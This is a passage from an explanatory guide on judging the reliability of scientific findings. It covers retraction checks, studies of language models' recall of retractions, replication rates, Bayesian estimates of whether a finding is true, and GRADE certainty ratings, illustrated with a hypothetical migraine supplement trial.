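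At the other extreme, ACM, a computing society, calls its threshold for retraction "extremely high". Its digital library opened in 1997, but the first ACM retraction in the database dates from 2020. ACM also moves removed works to an archive that the public can't see.

A clean record is only weak evidence that a paper is sound, since even a failed replication rarely leads to a retraction. Suppose 10% of papers in some field have a fatal flaw, and publishers retract 1% of the flawed ones. They would retract 10 of every 10,000 papers, and 9.9% of the remaining papers would still be flawed. An assistant that finds no notice for the migraine trial has ruled out one specific problem and should leave its estimate of the trial's reliability almost unchanged.

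### What models know from memory

Models often recall a paper's findings without recalling its retraction. Thelwall and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, assess the quality of 217 papers 30 times each from their titles and abstracts. Most of the papers had been retracted, some had corrections or unresolved concerns, and all had attracted a lot of attention online. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 73% of the papers received an average score between 3 ("internationally excellent") and 4 ("world leading"). The model's training cutoff can't explain these results, because only eight of the papers had their first serious concerns raised after it.

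The researchers also took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two thirds of the answers were at least partly positive. Some of these claims may be true, since a retraction doesn't make a claim false. But the model also endorsed a claim about the earliest known species of cheetah, even though the species' only fossil was a forgery and the journal had retracted the paper in 2012. The model was more careful about some prominent health claims, including three on COVID-19 that it doubted or rejected every time.

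Asking a model to rate a paper's quality is an indirect test of whether it can identify retractions, because it might have information about a retraction and not mention it. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models directly whether papers had been retracted, giving them only titles and abstracts and no web access. Of 161 widely discussed papers that journals had retracted before October 2023, GPT OSS 120B identified 18% as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%.

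A "no" from such a model is therefore weak evidence that a paper hasn't been retracted. If a paper had a 10% chance of having been retracted, a "no" from GPT OSS would lower that only to about 8%. Asking several models barely helps, because they tend to miss the same papers. The three models together recognized 36 of the 161 retracted papers, compared with 29 for GPT OSS alone.

The models rarely mislabeled sound papers as retracted. Across 34,070 sound papers from eight journals, they did so 28 times in nearly 49,000 usable answers based on titles and abstracts, and 55 times when given the full text. Some of these errors came with a detailed, entirely invented retraction notice. Even when a model correctly identified a retracted paper, its explanation of the retraction was usually partly or completely wrong, so an assistant that relied on it could easily confuse plagiarism with fabricated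 data.

Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a study by Metze and colleagues in which false alarms were much more common. The team gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers, including 50 retracted and 50 intact ones by Joachim Boldt, the researcher with the most retractions. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Joachim Boldt's intact papers, but only about 4.5% of those by other researchers named J. Boldt. The difference suggests that the chatbots were partly judging papers by their author's reputation.

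### What a lookup can fix

Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested tools closer to the ones people use in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026). They chose 15 retracted papers, the ten most cited and the five most recently retracted. For each paper, they asked nine free tools for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles, a summary of the paper, its retraction status, and the reason for the retraction. They asked every question twice, between June and September 2025.

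| Tool | Papers with all five answers correct (of 15) | Papers included in overviews without a warning (of 15) | Questions where a repeat changed the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 7% |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 16% |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 3% |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 16% |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 23% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 11% |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 9% |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 11% |
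| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 25% |

The three tools designed for research, at the bottom of the table, did worst. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that some of them search fixed databases that miss recent retractions. A tool may have left out a retracted paper only because it didn't find it, so a low number in the third column isn't always a success. With only 15 papers, small differences between tools mean little. Newer or paid versions may do better.

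A model can't remember a retraction that happened after its training ended, and these tests show that it often fails to recall earlier ones. Looking up a paper's status addresses both problems if the model sees the result. Models do respond to a retraction notice in their input. Thelwall's set of sound papers accidentally included three with "RETRACTED:" in the title, and the models caught eight of nine such cases when they had the full text. In the 2025 study, the researchers mistakenly submitted two retraction notices in place of abstracts, and GPT-4o-mini gave them average scores of 1.01 and 1.13, close to the minimum of 1.

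Giving a model web search doesn't guarantee that it will check for retractions. Labenbacher and colleagues recommend that developers build in a check against Crossref or PubMed instead of relying on the model's training. Some library software already does something similar. Third Iron's *About Article Retractions* explains that the company's BrowZine and LibKey products show a retraction and its reason when a reader follows a link to a paper. The products also flag papers that cite retracted work.

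An assistant could run the same check on every paper it is about to cite and add any notice to the model's input before the model answers. If the lookup fails or a paper has no DOI, the assistant should tell the user that it couldn't check the paper's status, since "no notice found" would suggest that it had checked.

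## Estimating how likely a single finding is to hold up

If the migraine trial still stands, an assistant has to estimate how likely its result is to hold up. It can start from a base rate, the share of similar findings that held up when other researchers tested them again, and then adjust for the details of this trial.

### How often findings replicate

SCORE, a research programme funded by the US defence agency DARPA, gives a base rate for the social and behavioural sciences. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports the programme's attempts to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The attempts succeeded for 151 claims, or 55.1%. Some papers supplied several claims, and the rate is 49.3% if each paper counts once.

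A replication counts as successful here if it finds a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. A result is *statistically significant* when its *p-value* is below 0.05, meaning that data at least this extreme would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no effect.

The median effect size also fell, from a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. A correlation of 0.25 means that one variable accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other, while 0.10 means about 1%.

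The "about half" figure depends on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 definitions and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate came from pooling the original result with the replication, which lets the original count towards its own confirmation. The lowest came from requiring the original effect to fall within the replication's 95% interval, so a replication that finds a real but much smaller effect counts as a failure.

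A failed replication doesn't prove the original claim false. The new study may miss a real effect by chance, differ from the original in some way that matters, or contain mistakes of its own. The New York Times (2026), for example, describes a dispute over the age of Monte Verde, an ancient hunting camp in Chile. The original team dated it to about 14,500 years ago, but an independent team has now dated it to between 4,200 and 8,200 years ago. The original team disputes the new dates, and settling the matter will probably take more research.

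A successful replication can mislead too, if it shares a flaw with the original study.

Rates from other projects are mostly similar, though they cover different kinds of research:

| Field | Sample | Share that replicated |
|---|---|---|
| Social and behavioural sciences (SCORE) | 164 papers | 49% |
| Economics and finance (within SCORE) | 24 papers | 42.5% |
| Psychology (within SCORE) | 58 papers | 49% |
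| Psychology (an earlier project) | 100 papers | 39% |
| Health behaviour | 41 claims | 46% |
| Cancer biology, in animals and cells | 50 experiments | under half |

The economics figure is uncertain because it rests on only 24 papers, and the differences between SCORE's fields could easily be due to chance. The cancer figure is incomplete. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the project planned to repeat 193 experiments but managed only 50, so nobody knows how the other 143 would have turned out. The data needed to calculate effect sizes were publicly accessible for just 4 of the 193.

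None of these figures is a base rate for supplement trials in patients. SCORE also left out qualitative research and claims of no effect, and it drew on fairly prominent journals. An assistant can use "about half" as a rough starting point for a positive finding in psychology or economics, but it needs another way to estimate how likely the migraine trial's result is to hold up.

### From a significant result to a probability

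Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, calculated the chance that a significant finding is true from three numbers:

- the *prior*, which is the probability that the claim was true before the study
- the study's *power*, which is its chance of getting a significant result if the claim is true
- the false-positive rate, which is its chance of getting a significant result if the claim is false, usually 5%

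Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true, with a power of 80%. They will get significant results for 80 of the 100 true ideas and for 45 of the 900 false ones (5%). Of the 125 significant findings, 80 are true, or 64%. As a formula:

chance true = (power × prior) / [power × prior + false-positive rate × (1 − prior)]

A letter by Pauker (2005), *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, gives a simpler version in odds:

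odds after the study = odds before × (power / false-positive rate)

The last term, the Bayes factor of a significant result, is 0.80 / 0.05 = 16 here. It turns odds of 1 to 9 into 16 to 9, which is again a probability of 64%.

The same method works for replications. A second significant result with the same power multiplies the odds by another 16 and raises the probability from 64% to about 97%. A failed replication has a Bayes factor of 0.20 / 0.95 ≈ 0.21, because a study gets a nonsignificant result 20% of the time when the effect is real and 95% of the time when it isn't. That lowers the probability from 64% to about 27%.

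The migraine trial was small, so its power was probably lower. Its interval of 0.2 to 3.8 days implies a standard error of about 0.92 days, which would give it roughly a 40% chance of detecting a true benefit of 1.6 days a month. The Bayes factor is then 0.40 / 0.05 = 8. The prior is harder to choose. Ioannidis used odds of 1 to 5, or about 17%, for early-phase trials, so 10% to 20% is a reasonable range for a previously untested supplement.

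| Evidence | Prior of 10% | Prior of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| The 60-person trial alone | 47% | 67% |
| A second trial of the same size also finds a benefit | 88% | 94% |
| A second trial of the same size finds no significant effect | 36% | 56% |
| A larger trial (80% power) also finds a benefit | 93% | 97% |
| A larger trial (80% power) finds no significant effect | 16% | 30% |

A failed replication by another small trial should barely lower an assistant's confidence in a finding, since such a trial would miss a real effect more often than not. A failed replication by a larger trial is much more informative. In *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*, Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) extended Ioannidis's formula to several studies of the same claim. They found that a few positive replications considerably raise the probability that the claim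 is true, but that underpowered replications help much less when the claim was very unlikely to begin with.

The chance that the supplement works also differs from the chance that another trial will find that it does. If the supplement has a 67% chance of working, a second trial of the same size has only about a 28% chance of a significant result (0.67 × 0.40 + 0.33 × 0.05).

### Allowing for bias

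The calculation so far assumes that the researchers planned one analysis and reported it whatever it showed. Ioannidis added a term, u, for the share of analyses that should have come out negative but are reported as positive, for instance because the team tried several outcomes and reported the best one.

If u is 10%, a tenth of the results that would have been nonsignificant are reported as significant. The migraine trial's false-positive rate then rises from 5% to 14.5% (5% plus a tenth of the other 95%), and its chance of a significant result if the supplement works rises from 40% to 46%. The Bayes factor drops from 8 to about 3.2, which lowers the estimated probability that the supplement works from 47–67% to 26–44%.

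Ioannidis worked through several kinds of study in this way:

| Kind of study | Prior odds | Power | Bias (u) | Chance that a significant finding is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-run randomised trial with adequate power | 1 to 1 | 80% | 10% | 85% |
| Small but well-run early-phase trial | 1 to 5 | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| Exploratory study of disease in a population, with adequate power | 1 to 10 | 80% | 30% | 20% |
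| Search through thousands of possible causes, such as genes | 1 to 1,000 | 20% | 20% | 0.15% |

The prior has a large effect. In the last row, a significant result still leaves the claim almost certainly false, because the researchers tested so many false ideas for each true one.

### Objections to the formula

The numbers in that table are assumptions, and critics have argued that they determine the result. In a response with the same main title, *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2007), the methodologists Goodman and Greenland called the argument partly circular. Only the study types given a prior probability of at least 50% ended up with a probability above 50%. Ioannidis (2007) replied that his results ranged from 0.1% to 85%, and that they matched how often later research had refuted findings from different kinds of study.

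Both sides agree that a finding's probability of being true depends on much more than its p-value. They disagree mainly about whether Ioannidis proved that most published findings are false, which an assistant doesn't need to settle. But the assistant's own estimate depends on the prior it chooses, so it needs to try more than one.

Goodman and Greenland also objected that the formula treats every significant result alike, although a p-value of 0.001 is much stronger evidence than one of 0.04. Ioannidis answered that the equations work with any threshold, and that many positive findings have only modest p-values.

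This objection lowers the estimate for the migraine trial, which has a p-value of about 0.03. False claims produce p-values of 0.03 as often as 0.001, but true effects produce more of the very small ones, so a result close to 0.05 is weaker evidence than the average significant result. Using the exact p-value reduces the Bayes factor from 8 to about 4.8 and puts the probability that the claim is true at 35% to 55%, before any allowance for bias.

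The bias term is more contentious. With u at 10%, even a perfect study can't multiply the odds by more than 10, so one study can't raise a claim with a 10% prior above 53%. Goodman and Greenland thought this dismissed too much good evidence. Ioannidis replied that many studies had documented strong bias, and that even without bias, most findings outside large randomised trials would probably have less than a 50% chance of being true.

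The value of u should vary by study. If the migraine team registered its main outcome and analysis before the trial and then reported exactly those, there was less room for selective reporting, and an assistant could use a lower value. If the registered outcome was headache severity but the paper reports migraine days instead, the assistant should use a higher one.

Goodman and Greenland also disagreed with Ioannidis's argument that findings are less likely to be true in fields where many teams work on the same question. They pointed out that more studies produce more false positives in total, but not a higher proportion of them.

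Suppose ten teams test a supplement, each with 40% power and a 5% false positive rate. At least one will get a significant result 99% of the time if the supplement works and 40% of the time if it doesn't. An assistant that knows only that some team found a benefit should therefore multiply the odds that the supplement works by about 2.5, rather than the 8 that would apply if only one team had tested it. The assistant can search trial registers for completed but unpublished trials of the supplement. Any that found no effect would count as a failed replication.

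A more basic objection is that effects vary in size, so claims about them aren't simply true or false. A supplement might prevent two migraine days a month, or one day a year. Neves, Tan and Amaral (2022), in *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, simulated research in which effects varied continuously and counted a claim as true only if its effect exceeded a minimum size. For the well-run randomised trial, the probability that the claim was true fell from 85% to between 76% and 84%, depending on how the effects were distributed. For the small early-phase trial, it stayed between 22% and 25%. Treating claims as true or false therefore seems to distort the probability only slightly, but it leaves out how large the effect is.

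### Why a first estimate is usually too large

The migraine trial could reach significance only if it found a benefit of at least 1.8 days a month, which is 1.96 times its standard error. If the true benefit is one day, every significant result in favour of the supplement must exaggerate it. Assuming normally distributed errors, one can work out by how much:

| True benefit (days a month) | Chance that the trial finds a significant benefit | Average benefit reported when it does |
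|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 2.2 |
| 1 | 19% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 59% | 2.6 |
| 3 | 90% | 3.2 |

Statisticians call this exaggeration the *winner's curse*. It can happen without misconduct, because an honest team running a small trial gets a significant result mostly when chance pushes the estimate upwards. The exaggeration is worst when the true effect is small, and a larger trial would reduce it. Neves and colleagues found that low power also makes a significant result more likely to point in the wrong direction, so a slightly harmful supplement can appear to help.

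SCORE's results fit this explanation. Of the papers where Tyner and colleagues could compare the two effects, 80% had a smaller effect in the replication than in the original. They expected some decline because the project chose only positive results.

An assistant can correct for the winner's curse by combining the trial's estimate with what it knows about similar treatments. Suppose the true effects of comparable supplements are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1 day. If both the effects and the trial's errors follow a normal distribution, the best estimate is

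trial's estimate × variance of true effects / (variance of true effects + variance of the trial's error)

or 2 × 1 / (1 + 0.84) ≈ 1.1 days. The 95% interval becomes −0.2 to 2.4 days. The standard deviation is an assumption, and a larger one would leave the estimate closer to 2.

The size of the benefit therefore needs more caution than its existence. If a second trial found a benefit of one day a month, the claim that the supplement prevents two migraine days a month would be wrong, but the claim that it may reduce migraine days could easily still be true.

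### What predicts replication

Some features of a study make its result more or less likely to hold up:

- **The p-value.** The further it is below 0.05, the better.
- **The sample size and the size of the effect.** Large studies of large effects have more power.
- **Whether the claim is about a simple effect or an interaction.** "The supplement helps" is a simple effect, while "the supplement helps women more than men" is an interaction, which usually takes a much larger sample to detect.
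- **How many ideas the researchers tested.** A trial of one promising treatment has a higher prior than the best result from a search through hundreds.
- **How much freedom the researchers had.** Ioannidis expected more false findings where outcomes and analyses are flexible, or where people have money or reputations at stake.

*Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (2019) tested statistical models on four replication projects and found that sample size, effect size and whether the effect was a simple effect or an interaction all helped to predict the outcome. A paper's wording may also help to predict replication. In a set of 299 studies from psychology and behavioural economics, *The Language of Non Replicable Research* found that adding a paper's text to details about the article and its authors improved predictions.

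The p-value alone is informative about whether a finding will replicate. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (Vu and Faridani, 2026) uses the spread of results across a field to estimate how often a finding with a given p-value would be significant again in a study of the same size. In three sets of experiments from economics, psychology and social science, the estimated chance was 10% to 25% at a p-value of 0.05 and 23% to 40% at 0.01. An economics experiment needed a p-value below 0.00006 to have an 80% chance.

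These rates are lower than SCORE's partly because SCORE's replications usually had larger samples than the originals and many of its original findings had p-values well below 0.05.

Vu and Faridani stress that a low chance of replication doesn't make a finding false. For an economics experiment with a p-value of 0.05, they estimate only a 16% chance that the true effect was close to zero. A successful replication of the same size would lower that chance to 2%, while a failed one would raise it only to 21%. The same p-value can mean very different things in different fields. In a set of 21 social science experiments from *Science* and *Nature*, the corresponding chance of a near-zero effect before any replication was 76%.

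### How well people and machines forecast replication

Researchers have also asked experts to predict whether findings will replicate. In a *prediction market*, participants buy and sell contracts that pay out if a finding replicates, and the final price serves as the forecast. SCORE used both a market and structured group discussions, and *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares the forecasts from both with the results of 37 replications.

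The Center for Open Science, a US non-profit that helped to lead SCORE, ran a three-round public competition for automated forecasts of replication. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports the median results of the first two rounds. Accuracy in the table below is the share of findings that a method classified correctly. AUC is the chance that the method ranked a finding that replicated above one that didn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

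| Method | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model (2019), tested on a new set of replications | 71% | 0.73 |
| SCORE's prediction market | 73% | 0.76 |
| SCORE's group discussions | 68% | 0.76 |
| Automated forecasts, round 1 (132 claims) | 51% | 0.53 |
| Automated forecasts, round 2 (130 claims) | 63% | 0.66 |

The methods were tested on different sets of findings, so small differences in the table mean little. Vu and Faridani compared their own forecasts with prediction markets more directly, on 70 findings. Their forecasts used only p-values and the sample sizes of the replications, and had a Brier score of 0.216, against 0.220 for the markets. Both scores are only modestly better than the 0.25 that comes from always forecasting 50%. The p-value method did better in economics, and the markets did better in social science.

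Early results for machine predictions of replication looked better than later ones. In 2022, Penn State's Institute for Computational and Data Sciences described a market of trading bots that was about 90% accurate, but the market scored only 68 of 192 papers. SCORE later tried three AI systems, and *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* reports that they failed to distinguish claims that replicated from those that didn't.

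Adding people to a prediction market of bots didn't clearly make its predictions more accurate. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) describes markets of people and bots run in 2023 on 30 SCORE claims. These markets had smaller average errors than bots alone in four of six fields, but they predicted only 16 of the 30 outcomes correctly. The bots alone got 17 right by predicting that every claim would replicate.

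In the competition's last round, teams forecast whether 41 claims about health behaviour would replicate. According to the Center for Open Science's *predicting replicability challenge round 3 results*, 8 of 15 teams beat the 0.25 baseline, down from all 15 in round 2. The forecasts were still somewhat informative, since 61% of the claims in the top fifth replicated, compared with 29% in the bottom fifth. But the most confident forecasts were too high, possibly because the teams had learned from earlier rounds, in which 52% and 55% of claims replicated, compared with 46% in this one.

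The published results suggest that an assistant should move only moderately away from the base rate when it judges a single paper in these fields. It needs an unusually good reason to give an unreplicated finding a 90% chance of holding up, such as a very small p-value from a large preregistered study. The results don't separate teams that used large language models from those that used other methods, so they don't show how well a current assistant would do.

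Looking for a replication is likely to help more than refining the forecast. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the forecasts were informative but far from perfect, and that replicating a study was much more informative. For the migraine supplement, a second trial with 80% power would raise a 67% estimate to 97% if it succeeded and lower it to 30% if it failed.

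## Grading a small body of evidence

An assistant can start from a replication rate, but it still has to judge the particular studies behind a claim. Many medical reviewers do this with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Core GRADE, a 2025 series in *The BMJ*, describes a simplified version.

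Raters assess each outcome separately, according to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* The same trial might give moderate-certainty evidence that a drug prevents migraines and very low-certainty evidence about a rare side effect.

### Choosing what to rate

Raters first need a precise claim to rate. Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 2*, offer two thresholds for defining it. With a threshold of zero, raters ask whether the treatment has any effect. The other threshold is the *minimal important difference*, the smallest change in an outcome that patients consider important. If the estimated benefit is above it, raters judge how certain they are that the true benefit is important. If the estimate is below it, they judge how certain they are that the treatment makes little or no difference.

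The choice of threshold can change the rating. In one review, corticosteroids prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 pneumonia patients, with a 95% interval of 6 to 52. The interval excludes zero, so the evidence is precise enough to show that the drugs save some lives. Raters lower the rating if the smallest important difference is 10 deaths per 1,000, because the interval includes smaller effects, but not if it is 5.

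### Starting high or low, then rating down

Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty. Evidence from non-randomised studies starts at low, because people who get a treatment may differ from those who don't in ways that researchers can't fully adjust for. Raters then consider five reasons to lower the rating, each of which usually costs one or two levels:

| Reason | Question | What a single study can reveal |
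|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Could the way the researchers ran the study have distorted the result? | A lot, if the paper describes its methods |
| Imprecision | Does the interval include effects that would change the conclusion? | A lot |
| Inconsistency | Do the studies disagree for no known reason? | Nothing |
| Indirectness | Do the patients, treatment, comparison and outcome match the question? | A lot |
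| Publication bias | Are less favourable results missing from the literature? | Only hints, such as who paid for the study |

**Risk of bias.** *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists common problems in trials, such as patients or staff who know who is getting the treatment, and missing results. Raters label each study as having a low or high risk of bias, then check whether the two groups' results agree. In another review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the low-risk trials found that the drugs shortened hospital stays by 1.0 day, while the high-risk trials found a reduction of 4.4 days. The reviewers used only the low-risk trials and didn't lower the rating. Raters can't make this comparison with a single study. If that study has a high risk of bias, they should normally lower the rating, unless the bias would have worked against the finding.

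**Imprecision.** Raters lower the rating by at least one level if the interval crosses the chosen threshold, and usually by two if it includes both an important benefit and an important harm. Even when the interval doesn't cross the threshold, they should be suspicious of a large effect in a small study, because later studies often fail to reproduce such effects. They then compare the number of participants with the *optimal information size*, the number a single trial would need to detect a modest effect reliably. For outcomes measured on a scale, such as days of pain, Guyatt and colleagues suggest 800 people as a rule of thumb.

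**Inconsistency.** *Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025) tells raters not to lower the rating for inconsistency when there is only one study. That doesn't show the finding is consistent, because nobody has done a second study that might have disagreed.

**Indirectness.** Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025) write in *Core GRADE 5* that differences in patients' age or general health seldom justify a lower rating, because treatments rarely have different relative effects in different groups. A bigger concern is a *surrogate outcome*, such as a blood test result that stands in for how patients feel or how long they live.

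Evidence can also become indirect over time. Trials in 2020 and 2021 found that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths from COVID-19. The part of the virus that the antibodies attach to was different in the later omicron variants, and the drugs worked much less well against them in laboratory tests. A World Health Organization panel decided that the original trials were now very indirect evidence and strongly recommended against the drugs. An assistant that checked only for retractions and failed replications could have missed this.

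**Publication bias.** Guyatt and colleagues describe a study of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA considered 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were not published and 11 were published as if they were positive. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive (48 of 51), while the FDA considered only 51% of all the trials positive (38 of 74).

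The usual statistical checks for publication bias need at least ten studies, so they can't help when there are only a few. An assistant should instead check trial registers, and be more suspicious when all the studies are small and industry paid for most of them.

### When to raise the rating

Raters can raise the rating of non-randomised evidence if it is otherwise sound and the effect is large, because confounding is less likely to explain a large effect. They consider raising the rating by one level if a treatment or exposure at least doubles or halves a risk, and by two levels if it changes the risk more than fivefold. Studies of sudden infant death, for instance, found that the odds were about 4.5 times higher for babies who slept on their fronts than for those who slept on their backs, which would justify raising the rating from low to moderate.

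Raters can also raise the grade if larger doses are associated with larger effects, though this can be misleading. Several studies found that the more coffee people drank, the more likely they were to have pancreatic cancer. Heavy smokers drank more coffee, and smoking was the cause.

Reports of treated patients with no comparison group usually receive a very low certainty rating, which matters for rare diseases known from a few case reports. But they can be good evidence of harms that rarely occur without treatment. A study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy found bleeding in 1.64 per 1,000 and a perforated bowel in 0.85 per 1,000. Guyatt and colleagues consider these rates as reliable as those from a rigorous trial because such events are so rare in other people.

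### One large trial can outrank two

The number of studies doesn't settle the grade. Saif-Ur-Rahman, Mamun and colleagues (2024), in *Oral killed cholera vaccines for preventing cholera*, reviewed the evidence for Cochrane, an international non-profit that publishes reviews of health research. For three uses of the vaccine Shanchol, they reported:

| Doses and follow-up | Trials | Participants | Reduction in cholera cases | Certainty |
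|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dose, two years | 1 | 204,700 | 39% | High |
| Two doses, two years | 2 | 168,540 | 64% | Moderate |
| Two doses, five years | 1 | 54,519 | 80% | High |

The one-dose result comes from a single trial in Bangladesh. Its 95% interval runs from a 30% to a 47% reduction, and the reviewers judged the trial's risk of bias to be low. The evidence is strong but thin, because nobody has replicated the result.

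The reviewers gave the two-dose result at two years a lower rating because the trials' results differed, with a 76% reduction in one and 45% in the other. If only the first trial had existed, they would have had no inconsistency to consider and might have reported 76% with high certainty. The second trial left readers better informed even though it lowered the rating.

In Core GRADE, a rating is the degree of confidence that the true effect is on one side of a threshold. Reviewers can be highly certain that a vaccine prevents some cholera and still have considerable doubt about how much. An assistant therefore shouldn't assume that a high rating for one study means its exact figure is reliable.

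### Grading the migraine trial

Suppose patients regard one fewer migraine day a month as the smallest important benefit. The trial's estimate of 2 days is above that threshold, so the claim to rate is that the supplement has an important benefit. The evidence starts at high certainty because it comes from a randomised trial.

The interval of 0.2 to 3.8 days crosses the one-day threshold, so the certainty rating drops at least one level for imprecision. The interval doesn't include any harm, so the rule about benefit and harm doesn't require a second drop. Guyatt and colleagues suggest also asking whether it would be fairer to tell readers that the treatment "likely" has an important benefit or only that it "may". A drop of one level fits "likely" and a drop of two fits "may".

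Comparing the result with a threshold of zero helps to settle this. The interval excludes zero, so the next step is to look at the sample size. For an outcome measured in days, the number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / MID²

where SD is the standard deviation of migraine days between patients and MID is the minimal important difference. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power. With 30 people per group, the trial's interval implies a standard deviation of about 3.6 days, so n is about 200, or 400 people in total. The trial had 60, which is 15% of that. Core GRADE suggests considering a loss of two levels when a large effect comes from fewer than 30% of the people needed, and 2 days is twice the smallest important benefit. That would give low certainty that the supplement has any benefit.

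If the evidence that the supplement has any benefit is of low certainty, the evidence that it has an important benefit can't sensibly be rated moderate, because an important benefit is also a benefit. It is more coherent to rate the evidence for an important benefit down two levels for imprecision, to low.

The other four reasons could lower the rating further:

- **Risk of bias:** Patients record their own migraine days. If the supplement had a distinctive taste, those taking it might have guessed and reported fewer. If the trial hid the treatment well and few people dropped out, this costs nothing.
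- **Inconsistency:** There is only one trial, so this can't lower the rating.
- **Indirectness:** The trial matches a question about adults with migraine. It would be a poorer match for a question about cluster headaches.
- **Publication bias:** If the manufacturer paid for the trial, or a register lists a similar trial that finished years ago without reporting results, raters could lower the rating to very low.

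The rating is therefore low, or very low if there are signs of bias or missing trials. If a larger trial enrolled 400 people and still found a benefit of 2 days, the interval would be about 1.3 to 2.7 days and would no longer cross the threshold. A well-run trial of that size could keep its high rating.

An assistant can also look for indirect evidence to fill a gap. A 60-person trial of a supplement is too small to reveal uncommon side effects, but researchers may have tested the supplement in larger trials for other conditions. Guyatt and colleagues note that a treatment's harms are often similar across conditions, although its benefits may differ.

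### Disagreement between raters

Two careful raters can give the same evidence different grades because grading depends heavily on judgment. In the cholera review, the results of the two trials of another vaccine, Dukoral, differed about as much as those of the two-dose Shanchol trials (96% and 95% on a standard measure of inconsistency). The reviewers rated the Dukoral evidence high and the Shanchol evidence moderate. Under Core GRADE's later rules, neither would lose a level for inconsistency if the question was only whether the vaccine works, because all the trials found a benefit.

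Disagreement can start earlier, when raters assess individual studies. Guyatt and colleagues report that raters often disagree when they use RoB 2, Cochrane's tool for judging the risk of bias in trials. Review teams also set different thresholds for rating a study as high risk. One team required a single serious problem, another required two out of seven, and a third required three out of eight. Guyatt and colleagues consider a threshold of one or two reasonable, but say that nobody knows how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias.

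A letter to *The BMJ* about *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, Hultcrantz and colleagues, 2025) argues that people often use GRADE to make flawed studies look credible.

Clarity Research's *Core GRADE Frequently Asked Questions* includes an exchange between GRADE's developers and a reviewer who had a single trial with only a handful of events. The trial's confidence interval ruled out the possibility of no effect, so applying the rules mechanically gave a rating that seemed much too high. The reviewer's group leader thought that GRADE should apply mainly to bodies of evidence, not to single studies.

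Gordon Guyatt, one of GRADE's developers, replied that people considering a treatment need to know how certain the evidence is, however few studies there are. He suggested lowering the rating by two or even three levels for imprecision, and pointed out that raters can suspect publication bias even when there is only one study. He added that if a rating conflicts with the raters' considered judgment, they have applied GRADE incorrectly.

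That advice prevents absurd ratings, but it also lets raters work backwards from the answer they expect. The usual defence of GRADE is that others can inspect its judgments. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* calls it a "reproducible and transparent framework", and the claim of transparency is stronger than the claim of reproducibility. If one rater says "low" and another "very low", their notes may show that they disagree only about whether an unpublished trial exists, which someone can then check. An assistant should therefore give its reasons along with any grade. "Low certainty, because there is one trial of 60 people and the benefit could be trivial" is more useful than "low certainty" because a user can see which reason they disagree with.

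### Questions that GRADE was not built for

Core GRADE covers comparisons between two treatments, or between a treatment and none. It has no starting level for a claim that a mayor once worked as a spy, that a village existed in 1400, or that a new training method improves a language model. An assistant that labelled such a claim "low certainty (GRADE)" would be borrowing authority from a method that doesn't apply. But most of the underlying questions still help:

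| GRADE's concern | A newspaper's profile of a local official | A paper on a new machine-learning method |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Did the reporter rely on the official's friends or rivals? | Did the researchers tune their own method more carefully than its competitors? |
| Imprecision | Does the article give a date, or only "in the 1990s"? | How many test questions and training runs were there? |
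| Indirectness | Does the article describe the event, or only a rumour about it? | Does the test measure the ability that the user cares about? |
| Publication bias | Would the newspaper have printed a denial? | Would the researchers have published a failure? |
| Inconsistency | Does another original record disagree? | Has another team got a different result? |

Imprecision is often easy to calculate for machine-learning results. A model that answers 70 of 100 test questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 61% to 79% for its accuracy, so a three-point lead over another model on a test of that size could easily be due to chance.

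GRADE's numerical rules don't carry over to testimony and documents. Nobody has worked out an optimal information size for eyewitnesses, and a single birth certificate may settle a date that ten memoirs leave in doubt. But GRADE could handle some studies of AI, such as a trial that randomly assigned doctors to work with or without an AI assistant and then measured how their patients fared.

### How well language models judge evidence

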